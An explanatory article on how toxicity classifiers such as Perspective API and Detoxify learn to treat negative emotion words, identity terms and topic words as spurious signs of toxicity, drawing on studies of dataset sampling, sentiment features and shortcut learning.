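# Negative emotion words as a spurious shortcut in toxicity classifiers

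## What does a toxicity classifier learn, and how can a word become a shortcut?

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a piece of text, usually an online comment, is to be rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use these models because their readers post more than their moderators can read. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, a team at The New York Times reviewed about 11,000 comments a day in early 2017, and the paper could still open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

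A toxicity classifier learns from many comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to those labels. Negative words, swear words and names of social groups are more common in the toxic comments than in the rest, so a model can match the labels well by reacting to these words, whether or not a comment harms anybody. It may then give a comment about a bereavement as high a score as one that bullies someone.

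Much of the research concerns two systems. One is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Other programs send it text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will keep it running until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

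Unitary's *Detoxify* is a set of models that anyone can download and run. Unitary trained the model it calls "unbiased" on Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million labelled comments from online forums, and since September 2021 has also trained it on Wikipedia comments.

### Scores and thresholds

The classifier only scores comments, and each website chooses a threshold score above which it acts on them. In Talk, a comment system that can use Perspective, the default threshold is 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Talk warns commenters whose text scores higher and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, Talk sends it to a moderator and publishes it only if the moderator accepts it. Most Perspective users set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*.

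A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also stops more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that score above the threshold. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research group, advised websites against automated moderation with Perspective because the models make too many errors, including false alarms on comments that resemble earlier toxic ones.

Researchers dispute Jigsaw's explanation of what a Perspective score means. In a passage of Perspective's documentation that a user copied to GitHub, Jigsaw says that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would see it as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real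 comment section. It is safer to use the scores only as a ranking, in which a comment at 0.8 is more suspect than one at 0.4 but not twice as bad.

### Toxicity, hate speech and four kinds of word

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues note that the instructions to raters were looser, allowing them to label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. Abuse is narrower than toxicity and means hostile language aimed at a person or group. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as their religion, and need not be rudely worded. For example, "People of that religion should lose the vote" contains no insult or swear word. The comment "what idiotic rubbish" under a film review is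 rude but is not hate speech, because it attacks no group.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the meaning of a word or text is. "Holiday" has high valence and "funeral" has low valence. Negative sentiment is an unfavourable attitude or feeling that a text expresses, whatever its target, so an insult and a complaint about a late train both have it. Low-valence words appear in comments for different reasons. Writers use evaluative words to judge someone or something, while emotion words name a feeling that someone has. Profanity means swear words, whether or not the writer aims them at anyone. Identity terms are a separate category because they name social groups and need not be negative. Each kind of word appears in both harmless and harmful comments, as these invented examples show.

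| Kind of word | Harmless use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative word ("disgusting") | The soup at that place was disgusting. | You are disgusting and nobody wants you here. |
| Emotion word ("afraid") | I am afraid of losing my job. | You should be afraid to walk home tonight. |
| Profanity ("shit") | Holy shit, what a goal! | Shut up, you piece of shit. |
| Identity term ("Muslim") | My neighbours are Muslim. | Muslim families have no place in this town. |

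Jigsaw's list of attributes reflects some of these distinctions. It defines an insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or a group, according to the wording reproduced in peRspective, a software package for using the service. A comment expressing disgust at soup therefore doesn't count as an insult. Profanity is a separate attribute that doesn't require a target.

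### How a model learns from labels

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the full procedure for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, a problem closely related to toxicity. At least ten paid raters judged each of about 116,000 comments. A comment's label can be the majority's answer or the share of raters who called it an attack, which is 0.7 if seven out of ten did. Models trained on the shares did better, even at predicting the majority's answer.

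Jigsaw also used shares of raters for Perspective, with three to ten raters per comment, according to the developer documentation that ModsysML's *Google* reproduces. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), raters labelled Civil Comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Almost 9,000 raters took part, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

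The Wikipedia models received only the text of each comment, without its author or the remark it answered. A program split the text into short sequences of words or characters. The simplest version, a logistic regression, gives each sequence a weight, which is positive if the sequence raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model's score moves away from the label.

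Later models are much larger. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that reads text byte by byte and a training set of 38 million labelled records. No single weight in such a network corresponds to a single word. But its training also reduces a cross-entropy penalty, and a word that helps to reduce that penalty can still strongly influence the network's score.

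### How "miserable" gains weight

Take an invented training set of 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "miserable" occurs in 60 of the toxic comments ("you miserable little man") and in 90 of the harmless ones ("I have been miserable since the funeral"). Then:

- the odds of toxicity over all comments are 1,000 to 9,000, or 0.11;
- the odds of toxicity in comments with "miserable" are 60 to 90, or 0.67;
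- the word multiplies the odds by 6.

Using the word reduces the model's total penalty even though most comments containing it are harmless. Suppose the model has no other information about the comments. If it ignores the word, its best score for all 150 comments is 0.1, the share of toxic comments in the whole set. If it uses the word, its best score is 0.4, the share of toxic comments among those 150. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the cross-entropy penalty on the 90 harmless comments from 9 to 46, but cuts the penalty on the 60 toxic ones from 138 to 55. The total falls by about a third, so training raises the score for harmless comments about funerals along with the score for insults.

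A threshold of 0.8 would not hold back a comment that scores 0.4. But the score would be above the threshold if the scale assumes, as Perspective's does, that half of all comments are toxic. The odds then start at 1, the word multiplies them by 6, and the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. This is a worst case, since a real comment contains other words, and "since the funeral" should lower the score.

The weight a word gets in training also depends on the other words in the comments. If most of the 60 toxic comments also contain "idiot" or "loser", a model that fits all its weights together can predict toxicity from those words and give "miserable" very little weight. So a model may not rely on a word even if it correlates with toxicity in the data. The correlation is spurious if the word does not itself make the comment toxic, and it becomes a shortcut once a trained model relies on it.

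The invented factor of 6 is plausible. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexual people. The odds of toxicity are therefore about 4.6 times as high for comments that mention them as for all comments. Raters decided what each comment referred to, so this figure is for a subject rather than a single word. Borkan and colleagues also note that, without constraints, machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

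### Why an ordinary test does not show the problem

Developers test a classifier on labelled comments held out of training. Wulczyn and colleagues split their labelled comments at random, using 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. Their best model had an AUC of 0.966 on the tuning set. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

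Splitting a dataset at random leaves similar word patterns in every part. If "miserable" multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 6 in the training set, it does roughly the same in the test set, so relying on the word helps a model in both. In the invented set, a model that reacts only to "miserable" has an AUC of 0.525, slightly better than chance. Even if a model flagged every harmless comment containing the word, its overall false positive rate would rise by at most one percentage point, because only 90 of the 9,000 harmless comments contain it, but the rate among those 90 would be 100%.

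Shortcuts are a general problem in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. Tests on pictures from the original source could not have shown which of the two it had learned. They also cite a network that recognises cows on grass in photographs but misses a cow on a beach.

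Detoxify shows that a classifier can score well on a test and still have a known weakness. Its first model, trained on Wikipedia comments, reached a mean AUC of 0.986 in a public competition on Wikipedia comments. In the same document, Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to label a comment containing swear words or insults as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even if the author is joking at their own expense.

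### Speer's complaint of 2017

Criticism of Perspective along these lines began within months of its launch. Robyn Speer, a developer of the language database ConceptNet, had published a tutorial showing how easily a programmer can accidentally build a racist sentiment classifier from standard parts. A month later, in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer accused Jigsaw of having actually built one. Speer wrote that Jigsaw used "toxicity" to mean anything with negative sentiment, and "negative sentiment" to mean whatever is treated as bad by word2vec, a program that infers a word's meaning from the words that appear near it.

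Speer's evidence was a handful of sentences typed into Perspective. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" scored 21%. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 9%, and one to get Mexican food scored 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and the same sentence about Islam scored 66%. Each pair is informative because it changes only one word, but those words are names, cuisines and religions, none of them negative. Speer gave only one example of negative sentiment, "Google, you made a very bad investment", which scored 61%. Speer did not give a score for the same sentence with "good", so it is unclear whether "bad" or the direct address to Google raised the score.

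In April 2018 Speer corrected part of the post to say that Perspective was not built on word2vec. Perspective's team attributed the higher scores for names such as DeShawn to how the model handled words outside its vocabulary. Speer maintained that the model had learned the same biases anyway.

By then, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) had discussed a report that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. It quoted an unnamed person familiar with the company, who explained that comments containing such phrases were very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language too. Jigsaw gives much the same reason in the documentation that ModsysML reproduces: comments about frequently targeted groups are over-represented among the toxic training examples. This is the mechanism of the "miserable" example, with an identity term in place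 of the emotion word. It supports what Speer found about the names of groups. The only evidence in Speer's post for the broader claim, that Perspective treated negative sentiment itself as toxicity, is the sentence about the investment.

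## Is negative sentiment a legitimate sign of toxicity or a spurious one?

Speer's complaint assumes that a toxicity classifier should not treat negative sentiment as toxicity. Other researchers see sentiment as useful evidence, and some have added it to their detectors. The two sides rely on different figures. Nearly all abuse is negative, which supports using sentiment as evidence, but only a minority of negative words are abusive, so a classifier that relies on sentiment alone raises many false alarms.

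### Why some researchers add sentiment on purpose

People can get abuse past a keyword filter by misspelling the words it looks for, for example by writing "kl urself". In *Subversive Toxicity Detection using Sentiment Information*, Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2019) reasoned that hiding the negative tone of a whole message is much harder than disguising a word.

They measured tone with three sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words scored for how positive or negative they are, and compared it with toxicity in three collections of comments, one from Reddit and two from Wikipedia. Comments with lower sentiment scores tended to be more toxic, with correlations from -0.20 to -0.40 depending on the collection and the method of computing sentiment. This link is modest. Squaring the largest figure gives 0.16, so sentiment accounts for at most about 16% of the variation in toxicity.

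Next they trained a neural network to detect toxic comments, with and without the sentiment scores as extra input. They also tested it on disguised comments, in which they had replaced common toxic words with harmless lookalikes, such as "kilt" for "kill". "Kaggle" in the table is the collection of Wikipedia comments from a public competition.

| Test comments | Accuracy without sentiment | Accuracy with sentiment |
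|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Kaggle, disguised | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia, disguised | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| Reddit | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Reddit, disguised | 87.1% | 88.0% |

The gain from adding sentiment is half a percentage point or less on ordinary comments, and on Reddit it could be due to chance. On the undisguised Kaggle comments, sentiment raised the network's recall (the share of toxic comments caught) from 93.0% to 95.2% but lowered its precision (the share of flagged comments that were toxic) from 93.1% to 92.1%. About half the test comments were toxic, so the network would have wrongly flagged roughly 8% of harmless comments with sentiment and 7% without it.

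Two of Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's examples show how sentiment can help or mislead a toxicity classifier. One comment begins "You make me sick to my stomach" and later mentions an "odious stench". It contains no swear word or common insult, and the network classified it as toxic only when given sentiment scores. The other comment reads "The bot sucks. No skills. Shut it down." With "sucks" disguised as "socks", the network again flagged it only with those scores. They count this as a success because the comment is labelled toxic. But it attacks a bot, and the same negative words would raise the score of any complaint about faulty software.

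*Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations* (Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, also casts some doubt on the idea that tone is what matters. They tried to predict from the first two messages of a Wikipedia discussion whether it would turn toxic. Predictions based on the messages' overall tone were 50.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the sentiment scores of the most positive and most negative individual words were 55.7% accurate. Adding those scores to a model that already used features such as politeness raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 60.5%. If single comments work the same way, the useful information in sentiment comes mostly from a few strong words, which a writer can also disguise.

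Newer data also link negative sentiment to toxicity. *Catching Stray Balls* (2025) compared problem posts on football forums with forum posts overall using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a problem post has a higher sentiment score than a forum post minus the probability that it has a lower one. The result was -0.5 for hateful posts, -0.47 for toxic posts and -0.3 for obscene ones. Ignoring ties, -0.5 means that a random hateful post is more negative than a random forum post about three times out of four. However, a classifier identified the toxic posts, so part of the difference may come from its sensitivity to negative words. The Reddit labels in Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's experiment have a similar weakness, since an automatic tool produced them.

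The link also depends on the kind of negativity. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) reports that more toxic users on Twitter and Reddit expressed slightly less pessimism, with correlations of about -0.13 for posts on the presidential election. The researchers had expected more toxic users to express more pessimism.

### Nearly all abuse is negative

The best evidence for sentiment as a cue comes from implicit abuse, which contains no plainly abusive word such as "scum". *Oddballs and Misfits* (Wiegand and Ruppenhofer, 2024) annotated abuse of identity groups in a dataset that combines seven earlier ones. Only 5% of the abusive texts lacked negative sentiment. Four out of five of those presented a group as odd, as in "Gays sprinkle flour over their gardens for good luck".

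Abuse can also look like praise, as in "You are so smart for a woman", an example from *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022). Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury add that fraudsters and sexual groomers tend to use a positive tone to lure victims, though most toxicity classifiers are built to detect rudeness and abuse, not fraud or grooming. A classifier that required negative sentiment would miss all such texts, but it would still catch most abuse of identity groups.

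The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless texts are negative, which the 5% figure doesn't measure. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the same proportion as in Civil Comments, and 95% of those, or 76, are negative. Suppose also that 30% of the 920 harmless comments, or 276, are negative because people complain about prices, mourn or report bad news. A classifier that flags every negative comment would then flag 352 comments, of which only 76, or 22%, are toxic. The 30% is invented, but even at 10%, more than half of the flagged comments would be harmless.

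### Most negative words are not abusive

In *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words* (2018), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues set out to identify which negative words are abusive. They sampled 500 nouns, 500 verbs and 500 adjectives from an existing lexicon of negative words, then added 150 abusive words by hand because the sample lacked some of the most typical slurs and insults. Five native English speakers judged each word, and the researchers counted it as abusive only if at least four considered it abusive.

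By this standard 551 of the 1,650 words, or 33.4%, were abusive. The additions inflate that figure, and among the 1,500 sampled words the share was 26.7%. It varied a great deal with the kind of word:

| Negative words in the sample | Share judged abusive |
|---|---|
| All 1,500 | 26.7% |
| Words that give the speaker's judgement ("ugly") | 32.8% |
| Words for a participant's own reaction ("disappointed", "horrified") | 9.7% |
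| Strong words ("filthy") | 32.0% |
| Weak words ("dirty") | 14.1% |

Judgements and reactions differ in much the same way as evaluative words and emotion words. In "Mary is ugly" the speaker judges Mary, whereas in "Peter was horrified" the speaker reports how Peter felt. The match is imperfect because the reaction words also include verbs such as "protested". Wiegand and colleagues explain the gap between judgements and reactions by noting that verbal abuse usually comes from the speaker, not from someone the speaker describes.

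A rule that flags every negative word would have perfect recall on this list, because every word on the list is negative. Its precision would be the share of abusive words shown in the table. Overall, nearly three out of four flags would be wrong. The rule would do worst on the reaction words, which people need to talk about grief, fear or disappointment, and nine out of ten of those flags would be wrong. The percentages imply that the sample contained about 400 reaction words, of which only about 40 were abusive.

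These shares count each word once, however often people use it, and a few very common insults could make up much of the negative language on a hostile forum. The raters also saw each word out of context. Requiring four votes out of five put many ambiguous words on the harmless side, so a looser standard would have given higher shares. But these choices alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one between judgements and reactions.

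Knowing whose view a word expresses also helped identify abusive words more than knowing which emotions are associated with it. Wiegand and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find abusive words and measured their F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. A classifier that always chose the more common answer scored 40.0. Using only the emotions associated with each word, such as anger or disgust, raised the score to 60.2, while using only whose view the word expressed raised it to 64.2.

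### Negative sentences about groups

A whole sentence gives a classifier more information than a single word does. In *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) built a dataset in which every sentence is negative, so negativity alone cannot separate the abusive sentences from the rest. The abstract contrasts the abusive "Muslims contaminate our planet" with the harmless "Muslims despise terrorism". The harmless sentence contains more negative words, "despise" and "terrorism".

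To build the dataset, the researchers searched Twitter for mentions of gay people, Jews, Muslims or women followed by a negative verb. They left out sentences with openly abusive words and removed hashtags, which often reveal the writer's attitude. They also spread the sentences over 965 verbs so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising a few of them. Five raters judged each of the 2,221 English sentences, and the majority decided the label. The raters found 56% abusive. The harmless ones include "Jews grieve for Orlando" and "Women dread return of Taliban overseas".

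The researchers' own classifier first determines whether a sentence describes a single event or a general habit. It treats reports of single events as harmless. It marks a general statement as abusive if the statement presents the group as a wrongdoer, or as liking something bad or disliking something good. Under these rules, "Muslims despise terrorism" is harmless because the group dislikes something bad. The first step distinguishes "Jews damage olive trees in West Bank", a news report, from "Jews damage our souls", although both have the same group and verb.

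The scores below are F1 averaged over the abusive and the harmless sentences. None of the classifiers had trained on this dataset.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Calls every sentence abusive | 36.0 |
| Perspective API | 62.2 |
| Best model trained on an existing dataset | 65.8 |
| Rules about events, wrongdoing and attitudes | 71.9 |
| The rules combined with that best model | 73.8 |
| One human rater | 81.8 |

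Calling every sentence abusive gives 100% recall and 56% precision on the abusive sentences. The precision is this high only because the researchers searched for a pattern typical of abuse. The best model trained on existing data came close to doing this, marking 98% of the abusive sentences and 80% of the harmless ones as abusive. Perspective marked 41% of the harmless sentences as abusive. Every sentence contains both a negative verb and the name of a group, so these errors cannot show which of the two caused them. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the results of the model trained on existing data to the group names, and add that its training set had very few plain negative sentences that were harmless.

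Perspective did about as badly when the abuse was not negative at all. On the sentences Wiegand and Ruppenhofer collected about groups behaving oddly, it averaged 62.9 for invented sentences and 68.3 for real tweets, while a human rater scored about 82.5 on each.

Even people can't clearly say whether some sentences in the 2022 dataset are toxic. "Women overuse makeup" could be a factual claim or a sneer. Atheists may find "Muslims surrender to God's will" abusive even if religious readers do not.

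### When a negative word is a shortcut

Whether sentiment counts as spurious depends partly on the definition of "spurious". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. It also discusses a stricter view, on which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because the rest of a sentence can always change how the word affects the label. On that view even "idiot" is a spurious sign of toxicity, since someone may write "I felt like an idiot". The stricter view can't help anyone decide which words are a problem, because it applies to all of them.

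Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two cases by asking what would happen if the text were different:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the sentence took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither the word nor the label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

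A feature is irrelevant if it has a low probability of being necessary and a low probability of being sufficient for the label. Speer's example of changing "Emily" to "Shaniqua" in a greeting involves an irrelevant feature, because the name has no bearing on whether the greeting is toxic. In "You are disgusting", however, the word "disgusting" is necessary, because almost any other adjective would make the sentence harmless. It is not sufficient, because it can also describe soup, which isn't toxic. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good model has to use words of this kind, and goes wrong only when it ignores the other words that matter.

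Negative emotion words tend to have little bearing on whether a comment is toxic. If a toxic comment contains "grieving", the toxicity usually comes from something else in the comment, so replacing "grieving" would not remove the toxicity. There are exceptions, such as "You should be afraid to walk home tonight", where "afraid" is part of the threat.

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, apply similar reasoning to negative emotion in abuse detection. They avoid the term "spurious correlation" because it suggests that the feature is irrelevant, and they consider negative emotion an important signal. The error, in their account, is treating it as enough by itself to make a text abusive. They wrote pairs of test sentences with words that a lexicon lists under the same emotion. The abusive sentences judge a group,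 while the harmless ones describe what has happened to it. Under sadness, the group is "known for being pathetic" in the abusive sentence and "crushed by the injustice" in the harmless one. Under fear, it is "just so scary" in the abusive sentence and "threatened by these policies" in the harmless one.

These arguments imply that **a cue, whether a single word or negative sentiment in general, is a shortcut when it still raises the model's toxicity score even though the target, intent and context make the text harmless.** The target is whoever or whatever the words are aimed at. Intent covers cases such as quoting an insult to object to it. Context is limited to the rest of the text the model receives, because the model cannot use anything outside its input.

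Applying the criterion requires texts that people agree are harmless. Replacing a negative word in such a text with a neutral one should barely change the score. If the score drops a lot, the word was raising it even though the text was harmless. The same replacement in a toxic text is uninformative, because the score should fall in that case.

Nejadgholi and colleagues found one classifier sensitive to negative adjectives, and they discuss a good test sentence, "They are terrible". It has no correct label by itself because the reader does not know who "they" are. A middling score is therefore reasonable and is not evidence of a shortcut.

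The sentence "Immigrants are terrible" is toxic because it condemns a whole group of people. The word "terrible" expresses that condemnation, so it is a legitimate sign of toxicity here. "Stop saying that immigrants are terrible" contains the same word but is harmless, because the intent is different. A model that still gives this sentence a high toxicity score because of "terrible" is using a shortcut.

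If "They are terrible" is about computers, it is a complaint about a product. It doesn't target anyone, so "terrible" should have almost no effect on the toxicity score. If the sentence scores much higher than "They are new", the model is relying on the word alone.

Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that a sentence calling singers "terrible" can be toxic or harmless depending on the definition. It is not hate speech, because singers are not a protected group. Under Jigsaw's definition, it is toxic if it is disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion, which is more likely in a choir's own forum than under a concert review. A website's operators therefore have to decide what counts as harmless before anyone can say whether the classifier is wrong to treat "terrible" as a sign of toxicity.

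## How does the way comments are collected tie certain words to the toxic label?

People choose which comments go into a training set before anyone labels them, and that choice can tie a word to toxicity. If most of the collected comments containing the word "football" are abusive, a model can learn that "football" is a sign of abuse.

Dataset builders seldom sample at random, because abuse is too rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, a builder who wants 1,000 abusive tweets has to pay raters to read roughly 33,000 to a million random ones.

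Builders therefore look where they expect abuse. They search for keywords, pick topics that attract hostility, or collect comments by particular users. Wiegand and colleagues compared six well-known datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. The mildest method, which they call boosted random sampling, starts with random comments and adds some that are likely to be abusive. For example, the Wikipedia comments used in the Kaggle competition include extra ones by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Wiegand and colleagues call it biased sampling when builders choose the topics or search terms from the start.

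### From a word list to a dataset

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, describe a keyword search in detail:

1. They took a list of words and phrases from Hatebase.org, which compiles terms that internet users identify as hate speech.
2. They searched Twitter for these terms and found tweets by 33,458 users.
3. They downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all.
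4. From the tweets that contained a listed term, they drew about 25,000 at random.
5. At least three paid workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The majority decided, which gave 24,802 labelled tweets.

The workers judged 5% of the tweets to be hate speech, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Researchers who merge hate speech and offensive language into one toxic class get a dataset that is about 83% toxic, compared with at most 3% for Twitter as a whole. The random draw in step 4 can't correct this, because by then only tweets with a listed term were left.

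The harmless tweets are unusual too. Davidson and colleagues note that the ones their classifier was surest about contained words such as "bird" and "charlie", which are on the Hatebase list but are seldom used hatefully. A tweet about feeling miserable after a funeral could enter the dataset only if it also contained a listed term, so the training data has few ordinary uses of emotion words. Tweets with a positive tone were also more likely to be in the harmless class.

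### How strongly each kind of word goes with the label

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured these connections before testing ways to remove them from trained models. Their main dataset was a boosted random sample of tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018, with 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 harmless ones. They divided the words they suspected into three classes:

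- **Swear words** are profanities that don't refer to a social group.
- **Slurs and similar group terms** include outdated, demeaning names for minorities, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for use among themselves.
- **Neutral identity terms** describe a minority without insulting it, such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim".

For each class, they computed the Pearson correlation between two yes/no variables: whether a tweet contains such a word and whether it has the toxic label. The correlation is 0 if toxic and harmless tweets contain such words equally often. It is 1 if every toxic tweet contains one and no harmless tweet does. Its square is the product of two differences:

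r² = [P(toxic | word) − P(toxic | no word)] × [P(word | toxic) − P(word | harmless)]

The correlation is high only if most tweets with the word are toxic and most toxic tweets contain the word. The last two columns of the table are for the Founta tweets. The share containing a word comes from the test data, and the share that is toxic follows from that share and the correlation.

| Word class | Correlation, Founta | Correlation, Davidson | Tweets containing one | Toxic share of those tweets |
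|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.67 | 0.26 | 25% | about 93% |
| Slurs and similar terms | 0.26 | 0.43 | 4% | about 98% |
| Neutral identity terms | 0.04 | 0.03 | 5% | about 47% |

Slurs have a low correlation with the toxic label because only about 11% of toxic tweets contain one. But almost every tweet that contains a slur is toxic, so a model can still learn to treat a slur as near-certain proof of toxicity. Neutral identity terms are a much weaker sign, since 47% of the tweets containing them are toxic, compared with 37% of all tweets.

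Slurs correlate more strongly with the toxic label than swear words do in the Davidson data, probably because the data was collected by searching for slurs. But the highest correlation, 0.67 for swear words, comes from the dataset that did not start from a keyword list, so keyword search can't be the only cause. People swear when they abuse each other, and raters may also label swearing as toxic when it harms nobody.

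### When the topic becomes the signal

Biased sampling can also tie unrelated words to abuse. Wiegand and colleagues studied what was then the most widely used dataset for abuse detection, a collection of tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. The ten words most closely associated with abuse in that dataset include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta tweets, the top ten are all swear words, slurs or insults.

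Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for terms likely to occur in abusive ones. The search brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a lot of them sexist, but little everyday talk about football. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It marked 70% as abusive, but when they read the tweets themselves, they judged no more than 5% to be abusive.

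They also measured how much the classifier's score depended on such words. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.

| Test of the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Other tweets from the same collection | 80.5 |
| The same, after removing 17 search terms from the data | 76.3 |
| The same, after removing 25 topic words from the data | 74.7 |
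| Five other datasets | 53.0 to 61.7 |

The 25 topic words came from the 100 words most associated with abuse, so the drop of almost six points is a minimum. The much larger drop on other datasets could have several causes, because those datasets come from different websites and their builders defined abuse differently. However, a classifier trained on the Founta tweets scored 84.7 on the Wikipedia comments, so a change of website doesn't always cause such a large drop.

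Words can also become tied to the toxic label when a few people write most of the toxic comments. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on that data by recognising words that those three accounts use often.

### Finding the words

Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, use the same measure to look for lexical artifacts, their term for words or parts of words that strongly predict a label in a dataset. For a word t and a class c such as "abusive", it is

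PMI(t, c) = log₂ [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ]

where p(t, c) is the probability that a text contains the word and belongs to the class. The fraction equals the abusive share among texts with the word, divided by the abusive share among all texts. With a logarithm to base 2, each extra point means that the word doubles the share once more.

In one of the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, 14.3% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. The PMI between the word and the abusive label is log₂(0.80/0.143), or about 2.5. A word that occurs only in abusive posts would have a PMI of 2.8, the highest possible in that dataset.

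A word that occurs once, in an abusive post, also gets 2.8, so PMI alone ranks rare accidents above well-supported patterns. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, instead use a test statistic that grows with the number of occurrences n:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. With p₀ at 14.3%, z is about 30 for the 256 mentions of "Jew" and 2.4 for a word seen once. When a researcher tests tens of thousands of words at once, only values above roughly 5 are convincing.

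Ramponi and Tonelli applied PMI to hate speech datasets from Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose builders had avoided keyword and user searches. Some words still predicted the label strongly. These words differed by platform and were mostly about race on Stormfront and about religion on Gab. Better sampling therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The datasets date from 2018 to 2021, and it is unclear how many builders in 2025 and 2026 have stopped using keyword search.

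Two annotators then sorted the 200 most predictive items. They called an item authentic if it could carry information about hate, such as "stupid", "disgusting", "filthy" and "evil", and spurious if nobody would expect it to, such as "muslim", "women", "people" and "country". This sorting helps find words like "football", but it is too coarse for evaluative words such as "disgusting", which can be both informative and misleading.

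### Is every word correlation an artifact?

The strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious comes from Gardner and colleagues, who reject the distinction between authentic and spurious words. For example, "amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They conclude that each word should occur equally often with each label in a dataset that tests understanding.

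They also show how selection moves a dataset away from that ideal. Suppose that 100 comments contain a certain word and 50 of them are toxic. A collector keeps all the toxic ones but discards each harmless one with probability r. That leaves 50 toxic comments and 50(1 − r) harmless ones, so the toxic share is

50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 if r is 0, 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 0.91 if r is 0.9. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more comments in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and only makes the false pattern look more statistically certain.

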